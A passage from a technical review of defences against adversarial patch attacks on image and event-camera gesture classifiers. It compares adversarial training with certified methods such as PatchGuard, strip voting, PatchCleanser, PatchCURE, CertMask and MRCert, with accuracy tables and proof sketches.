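On the traffic signs, training at one position gave almost no protection elsewhere. The network trained on patches near the top left corner was 97.0% accurate against patches there but only 14.4% accurate against patches at random positions, compared with 30.8% for the network trained on random content. The corner was easy to defend, since even the network that had seen no patches was 87.5% accurate against attacks there. Training at random positions raised accuracy against randomly placed patches to 88.7%.

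The case for optimising positions during training is weaker than the table suggests, because searching for a position takes extra computation. When Rao and colleagues allowed every training attack the same 50 runs of the classifier, the CIFAR-10 network trained at random positions had an accuracy of 64.3% against patches at optimised positions, compared with 43.5% for the network trained with a full position search. The 64.3% is also higher than any figure in the last column of the table. On the traffic signs, training with a search that tried one direction at a time, and so needed less computation than the full search, gave 89.6%, compared with 80.0% for random positions. Random positions are therefore a reasonable choice when computation is limited, but neither approach was better on both datasets.

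The strength of the attack used in testing matters at least as much. The CIFAR-10 network trained at random positions was 81.9% accurate against attacks with 100 optimisation steps and three attempts per image. Its accuracy fell to 42.8% with 1,000 steps, so stopping at 100 would have nearly doubled the reported robustness.

Li and Ji replaced the step-by-step attack with their patch-generating network, which they call the Generative Dynamic Patch Attack. During training, this generator tries to maximise the classifier's loss while the classifier tries to minimise it:

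min over the classifier, max over the generator, of E [ L( f(x'), y ) ],

where x' is the patched image. Producing a patch takes one run of the generator instead of dozens of optimisation steps. As the classifier learns to resist the current patches, the generator has to look for other weak places.

They compared the result with two other defences, training on small perturbations of the whole image and training on patches placed by an exhaustive grey-square search. They tested all three against adversarial eyeglass frames on faces, adversarial stickers on road signs and, on ImageNet, square patches made with Karmon and colleagues' method. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the strongest version of the attack they tried.

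| Training | Faces, eyeglass frames | Road signs, stickers | ImageNet, 5% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% → 0.0% | 98.7% → 24.3% | 76.6% → 0.1% |
| Small perturbations | 97.3% → 36.6% | 97.5% → 42.5% | 62.4% → 12.0% |
| Grey-square search | 99.0% → 85.9% | 92.9% → 90.8% | 62.0% → 50.6% |
| Generated patches | 99.6% → 94.9% | 98.5% → 94.6% | 62.2% → 53.2% |

On ImageNet, the defence lowered clean accuracy by more than 14 points, in contrast to Rao and colleagues' results on smaller images. Some of this loss may come from training on only 10,000 images, ten per class, since all the adversarially trained networks ended up near 62%.

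The face test covers 470 photographs of ten people. The number of images in the road-sign test is uncertain. The paper describes a test set of 40 stop signs, but an accuracy of 94.6% isn't possible with 40 images.

### Positions, sizes and shapes outside the training set

Li and Ji's face and road-sign classifiers trained only on square patches but also resisted eyeglass frames and groups of stickers, which is good evidence that robustness can carry over to new shapes. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, robustness also carried over from patches made for single images to universal ones. Universal patches aimed at one CIFAR-10 class reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 25.2%, but the network trained at optimised positions kept 90.9%, almost its clean accuracy. A universal patch is a weaker attack, though, because it can't exploit the details of a particular image.

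Li and Ji trained their ImageNet classifier on patches covering about 10% of the image and tested it on patches covering 1%, 2% and 5%. Accuracy fell as the patches got larger, from 58.3% to 56.9% to 53.2%. Rao and colleagues trained and tested their defended networks on patches of a single size. Neither paper reports results for patches larger than those used in training.

Patch position is the least settled of the three. Li and Ji tested the defended classifiers with eyeglass frames and stickers in set places and with patches made by a random-location method, but not with an attack that searches for the worst position. Rao and colleagues ran such a search and found that nearly any allowed position could work against the ordinary network, while attacks on the patch-trained networks had to move to particular spots. But they kept every patch out of the central 10 × 10 pixels, in both training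 and testing, so that it couldn't hide the object.

These experiments date from 2020 and 2021. In Kimhi and colleagues' 2025 tests, adversarial training barely reduced the success of randomly placed patches against a ResNet-50, so there is little reason to assume that adversarial training in general stops patches. This may happen when the training uses small perturbations, which left Li and Ji's ImageNet classifier (second row) with only 12.0% accuracy against a 5% patch.

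For a gesture classifier, keeping training patches out of the centre would leave out some of the positions that matter most. Büchel and colleagues placed their patches within the area of the gesture, and their own adversarial training used small changes to the events instead of patches. A closer defence would shift each recording and place the patch independently, minimising

E [ max L( f((1 − M)Tx + Mp; w), y ) ],

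with the patch allowed anywhere in the frame, including on top of the arm. The network would then see right-hand waves on both sides, and patches on both sides that had nothing to do with the label. Where a patch hides most of the movement, however, no amount of training can recover the gesture.

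## Limiting how much one image region can decide

Certified defences limit how much any one region of an image can contribute to the prediction. If the limit is tight enough for a given image, the designer can prove that no patch up to a stated size changes the prediction, whatever the patch's content and position. Adversarial patch training gives no guarantee against attacks stronger than those used to test it.

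### Why a small patch outvotes the rest of the image

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) investigated how patches defeat a ResNet-50. This network turns a 224 × 224 image into a 7 × 7 grid of features, applies global average pooling, and computes class scores from the averages. The last step is linear, so computing scores at each grid position and then averaging them gives the same result. The network is therefore averaging local predictions, one per position, and it picks the class with the highest average score.

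The researchers added patches covering 3% of the pixels to 5,000 ImageNet photographs and to the validation sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Share of wrong predictions | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, without a patch | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Local, with a patch | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Final, with a patch | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

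The final prediction depends on more than the number of wrong local predictions. On clean ImageNet photographs, most local predictions are wrong, yet ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of images correctly. On ImageNette, almost 44% of local predictions stayed correct under attack, but fewer than 1% of final predictions did.

Xiang and colleagues identify two causes. First, each feature has a receptive field of 483 × 483 pixels, which is larger than the whole image, so even a small patch falls within the receptive fields of most features. (A feature depends much more on the centre of its field than on the edges, which may be why some local predictions survive.) Second, the model averages scores across positions. The patch produced extremely large scores for the wrong class at some positions, and a few such values can dominate an average.

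### How many features a patch can reach

Suppose a patch is p pixels wide, each receptive field is r pixels wide, and neighbouring fields start s pixels apart. A field overlaps the patch if it starts anywhere between r − 1 pixels before the patch's first pixel and the patch's last pixel. That makes p + r − 1 possible starting points, of which only every s-th belongs to a feature. The patch can therefore corrupt at most

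⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features along each side, where the brackets mean rounding up.

PatchGuard uses BagNet-17, a variant of ResNet-50 whose smaller filters reduce the receptive field to 17 pixels. Its fields start 8 pixels apart, which gives 26 × 26 = 676 features. A patch 32 pixels wide, about 2% of the image, can affect at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 features per side, or 36 in all. An ordinary ResNet-50 has receptive fields of 483 pixels that start 32 pixels apart. The same formula, rounded up, gives 17 features per side, but the grid has only 7 per side, so the patch can affect all 49 features.

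Small receptive fields reduce accuracy because each feature is computed from less of the image. BagNet-17 classifies 56.5% of ImageNet images correctly, about 20 percentage points less than ResNet-50. Small receptive fields are also not a sufficient defence by themselves. Under plain averaging, the 36 corrupted features outweigh the other 640 if each favours the wrong class about 17.8 times as strongly as the others, on average, favour the right one. An ordinary network doesn't prevent such values, so a defence also has to change how the network combines its features.

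### Clipping the local scores

An earlier defence, Clipped BagNet, passes every local score u through tanh(0.05u − 1), which always lies between −1 and 1. A score of 20 becomes 0, a score of 60 becomes 0.96, and a score of 600 becomes almost exactly 1, so an attacker gains little from extreme values.

After clipping, k corrupted features can favour the wrong class over the right one by at most 2k in total. The image has a certificate if the remaining features favour the right class by more than 2k in total. With 36 corrupted features, the other 640 must favour the right class by more than 72, an average of about 0.11 each.

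Clipped BagNet certifies only 7.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image area. Xiang and colleagues point out that it leaves the attacker's values in the sum and that the network isn't trained for certification.

### Removing the strongest window

PatchGuard's own method, robust masking, removes suspicious values altogether. For each class, it sets negative local scores to zero and slides a window over the feature grid. The window is as large as the area a patch could corrupt, 6 × 6 features in the example above. The method finds the window position with the most evidence for that class, deletes that evidence, and adds up the rest. It then predicts the class with the largest remaining total.

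In an invented example, each of ten positions in a row gives 1 point to the right class and 0.5 to a wrong one, and a patch can corrupt two neighbouring positions. At those two positions, the attacker sets the right class to 0 and the wrong class to 3. The wrong class now leads 10 to 8. Robust masking deletes the highest-scoring pair of neighbouring positions for each class, which puts the right class ahead 6 to 4.

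No other choice of values would help the attacker. The deleted pair always holds at least as much evidence as the corrupted pair, since the corrupted pair was also a candidate for deletion. The wrong class can therefore never finish with more than the 4 points it had outside the patch. The attacker can at most wipe out two of the right class's positions and let the defence delete two more, which leaves 6 points. (If negative scores were allowed, the attacker could lower the right class's total much further.) If the wrong class had started with 0.8 points per position, its limit would be 6.4, and the image would have no certificate.

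The proof for a real image repeats this comparison for every window position and every wrong class. On a 26 × 26 grid, a 6 × 6 window has 441 positions, and every possible patch falls within at least one of them. The network processes the image only once, because the remaining calculations are addition. On ImageNette, PatchGuard took 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.1 for BagNet-17 alone.

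A medium-sized receptive field works best. Against a patch covering 2% of the image on ImageNette, PatchGuard certified 86.7% of images with 17-pixel fields, compared with 86.0% with 33-pixel fields and 82.8% with 9-pixel fields. Larger fields let a patch corrupt more features, but smaller fields make the network less accurate even without an attack.

### Voting over strips

In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) directly limit how much of the image each prediction can use. Their classifier predicts a class from one vertical strip at a time, with the rest of the image blanked out, and the class predicted for the most strips becomes the final prediction.

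A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so it has 32 strips that are 4 pixels wide, one starting at each column, with those at the right edge wrapping round to the left. A patch 5 pixels wide overlaps 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of them, wherever it is. At worst, the attacker moves 8 votes from the right class to another, which reduces the lead by 16. A lead of 17 votes is therefore always safe, and 16 is enough if the tie-breaking rule favours the right class.

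With these settings, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of 5,000 test images, and the classifier was 83.8% accurate without an attack. An earlier defence, which calculates the range of values each feature could take under attack, certified 30.3% and was 47.8% accurate without an attack. On ImageNet, strip voting certified only 13.9% of images against a 42 × 42 pixel patch.

The classifier may also abstain on a strip or vote for several classes. This made little difference on CIFAR-10, but on the handwritten digits of MNIST it raised the certified share from 22.2% to 53.2%. Many strips of an MNIST image are completely black, and a classifier that must pick one class votes arbitrarily on them.

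Counting votes does not take into account that the corrupted strips are adjacent. When Xiang and colleagues applied robust masking to the strips, the share of ImageNet images certified against a 2% patch rose from 14.0% to 15.7%.

### Sweeping masks over the image

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) keeps the large receptive fields and tries to cover the patch instead. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the method tries masks all over the image. The masks must be chosen so that wherever a patch of the stated size is, at least one mask covers it completely.

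For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six mask positions per side, the paper's formula gives masks 64 pixels wide, placed at most 33 pixels apart. A patch starting at pixel 32 just fits inside the first mask, and one starting at pixel 33 fits inside the second. In two dimensions this gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

The classifier first labels 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the labels agree, the method returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy with a minority label, adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask, and classifies the results. If all the results match that copy's label, the method returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, the method returns the majority label.

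An image has a certificate if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every possible pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. The proof considers the three ways in which the method could return a wrong label for a patched version:

- All 36 copies agree on a wrong label. This can't happen, because one mask hides the patch and that copy gets the right label.
- A wrong minority label passes the second round. This can't happen either, because one of the second masks hides the patch, and that copy gets the right label and breaks the agreement.
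- The majority label is wrong and wins by default. In that case the right label is in the minority, on the copy whose mask hides the patch. All its second-round copies are free of the patch, so they agree, and the method returns the right label before it reaches the default.

The argument holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the method. The method takes more computing time because the classifier runs at least 36 times per image. Using fewer masks is faster, but each must be larger to leave no gaps. With only two masks along each side of the image, each would be 128 pixels wide and hide a third of the image. At its fastest setting, PatchCleanser took 79 milliseconds per ImageNet image and certified 44.3% of images. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds and certified 62.2%.

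### Moving the patch or moving the image

All these certificates cover every patch position, but they don't make the classifier translation-invariant. Each certificate applies to one fixed image and everything an attacker could add to it, so a copy shifted by one pixel needs its own check. The certificates don't depend on invariance either. PatchCleanser's proof doesn't require the classifier to ignore position, and the method works with vision transformers despite their position embeddings.

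Global average pooling gives many networks part of their translation invariance, but it also lets a few extreme values determine the prediction. PatchGuard replaces it with a step that deletes the strongest window, wherever that window is, so a classifier can have certified robustness to patches without making its decision depend on position.

### Accuracy and computing cost

*PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines small receptive fields with masks. It splits a vision transformer into two parts. The first part runs once and limits attention to small groups of tiles, which stops a patch's effect from spreading across the whole image. The method then applies PatchCleanser's masks to the resulting features, so only the second part has to run repeatedly. Placing the split later in the network reduces the amount of repeated computation.

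They compared their defence with earlier ones on ImageNet, running them all on the same graphics card against one 32 × 32 pixel patch that could be anywhere in a 224 × 224 image. Both accuracies are shares of all test images, and the speeds are for clean images.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ViT-B) | 83.7% | 0% | 191.7 |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 7.1% | 181.5 |
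| Strip voting (Levine and Feizi) | 44.4% | 14.0% | 1.5 |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 177.4 |
| Strip voting with a vision transformer | 73.2% | 38.2% | 0.8 |
| PatchCURE, latest split | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| PatchCURE, split after 9 of 12 layers | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| PatchCURE, most robust version | 82.5% | 61.6% | 2.0 |
| PatchCleanser | 82.5% | 61.1% | 2.1 |

The fastest version of PatchCURE runs almost as fast as the undefended network and certifies 18 percentage points more images than PatchGuard. A version that certifies another 17 points is about 95 times slower. In the fast version, attention groups the tiles into seven vertical bands, each 32 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can straddle two bands, so a mask may have to hide about 29% of the features rather than 8% of the image. This probably accounts for much of the 17-point difference.

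A certified accuracy of 61.6% means no attacker within the stated limits can push accuracy on these test images below 61.6%. The other 38.4% include images that the network misclassifies even without an attack and images for which the proof fails even though there may be no successful attack.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figures for this dataset and patch size, with 84.5% clean and 75.5% certified accuracy. It uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them hide any given patch. If the classifier's labels for the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly six times, the method returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

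The 75.5% figure may not be a certified accuracy in the same sense as the others. The paper's theorems establish how many masks are needed to cover every patch position, but the voting rule needs a separate proof. As described, the rule can fail. For example, the six copies without the patch might get the right label, along with one copy in which the patch is partly visible. The right class then appears seven times instead of six, and if the patch controls the remaining copies, the majority label is wrong.

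Xiang and colleagues' PatchCleanser paper reports 74.3% for Minority Reports, a defence that only detects patches and so needs agreement under one mask rather than two. CertMask's figure is suspiciously close to this.

The single round of masking may not save time either. Lyu and colleagues used masks 48 pixels wide for this patch size, for which their formula gives 1,176 masked copies per image. PatchCleanser needs 36 when the image is clean and all its masked copies get the same label.

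*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. PatchCleanser's certificate applies to a clean image with a known label, but a deployed system receives images that may already contain a patch. If a patch fools the underlying network, PatchCleanser and PatchCURE may still recover the right label, but they can't certify it. Their check requires every masked copy to get the same label as the unmasked image, and the copy whose mask hides the patch gets a different one.

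MRCert tests combinations of up to four masks, which lets it certify some patched images as well. Against a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, it reached 81.3% clean accuracy and certified 39.5% of clean images, compared with 81.4% and 53.4% for PatchCURE in the same tests. For 15.6% of images, its guarantee covers both the clean image and every patched version. Checking all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card.

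The researchers also attacked 500 ImageNet images with real patches of this size. PatchCURE labeled 62.2% of them correctly but certified none, while MRCert labeled 49.0% correctly and certified 24.8%. Whether MRCert's certificates justify its lower accuracy depends on whether the user can act on them, for example by sending uncertified images to a person.

Other recent work extends these guarantees. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies multi-label classifiers by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies detection for some images whose masked copies receive different labels. Detection is a weaker guarantee than recovering the right label, because an attacker can still disable the system by triggering an alarm every time.

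### One patch of a known size

The figures above assume a single square patch no larger than the defender expects. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser under broader assumptions, using 500 ImageNet images. Against one square patch covering 1% of the image, it certified 68.2% of the images. Allowing any rectangle of the same area, from long thin strips to near-squares, required six mask shapes and lowered the share to 49.8%. Two squares of 1% each lowered it to 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one square of 2%.

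Larger patches are harder still to defend against, even when the defender knows their size and adapts the masks to it. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5% against one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image.

If the patch is larger than expected, a mask may no longer hide it and the proof no longer applies. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls PatchGuard's guarantees brittle for this reason. A defender can plan for a larger patch with a modest loss in certified accuracy. On ImageNette, PatchGuard certified 89.0% of images against a 1% patch with a window of the right size, and 86.0% with a window meant for a 4.5% patch.

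Strip voting depends less on guessing the patch size in advance. The defender can count the votes first and then calculate the largest patch the lead can withstand. With 4-pixel strips, a lead of 17 votes is enough for patches up to 5 pixels wide, and a lead of 23 is enough for patches up to 8 pixels wide. In Levine and Feizi's experiments, the best strip width hardly depended on the patch size, so one trained network can be used for many sizes.

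### Small objects and gestures

These defences also need enough evidence for the right class to remain when part of the image is lost. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena and Verma (2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic-sign images with normally trained classifiers, because a single mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. They trained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra emphasis on the centre of the sign, which raised the certified share for a ResNet-50 from 4.8% to 60.0% without changing the proof.

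Gesture recordings could pose a similar problem. In the three-position gesture classifier, all the evidence for a clap comes from the centre. Robust masking with a window of one position would delete that evidence and leave every class with a score of 0. In a real recording, a mask over the moving arm may leave too little to identify the gesture.

Defences tested on event-camera gestures include the adversarial training of Büchel and colleagues and the noise filters in *R-SNN* (2021). In one *R-SNN* example, an attack made a network label a left hand wave as a hand clap, and filtering the events restored the correct label. Neither defence provides a certificate against patches.

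PatchCleanser's proof doesn't depend on the input being a photograph, so it could in principle apply to event data. The extension described here is a derivation, not a published result. A mask would delete all events within a square for the whole recording, and the guarantee would hold as long as the patch stayed inside one of these squares. For a patch 20 pixels wide in DVS Gesture's 128 × 128 frame, six masks per side would each need to be 38 pixels wide. Two of them could cover much of an arm, so the network would probably need training on masked recordings, as with the traffic signs. Strip voting would probably need the option to abstain, since many strips of an event recording are nearly empty, like those of an MNIST digit.

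Some of the attacks on gesture classifiers would fall outside any such guarantee because a small mask cannot cover them. Marchisio and colleagues switched on the entire border of the frame, and the laser flash of Riaño and colleagues filled the camera's whole view.

If a patch does stay within one small region, the classifier could keep using position as evidence. When an attacker adds events to the right side of a clap recording, masking those events leaves the clap in its usual place. A network that expects claps in the centre can still recognise it, as long as the mask doesn't also cover the hands.
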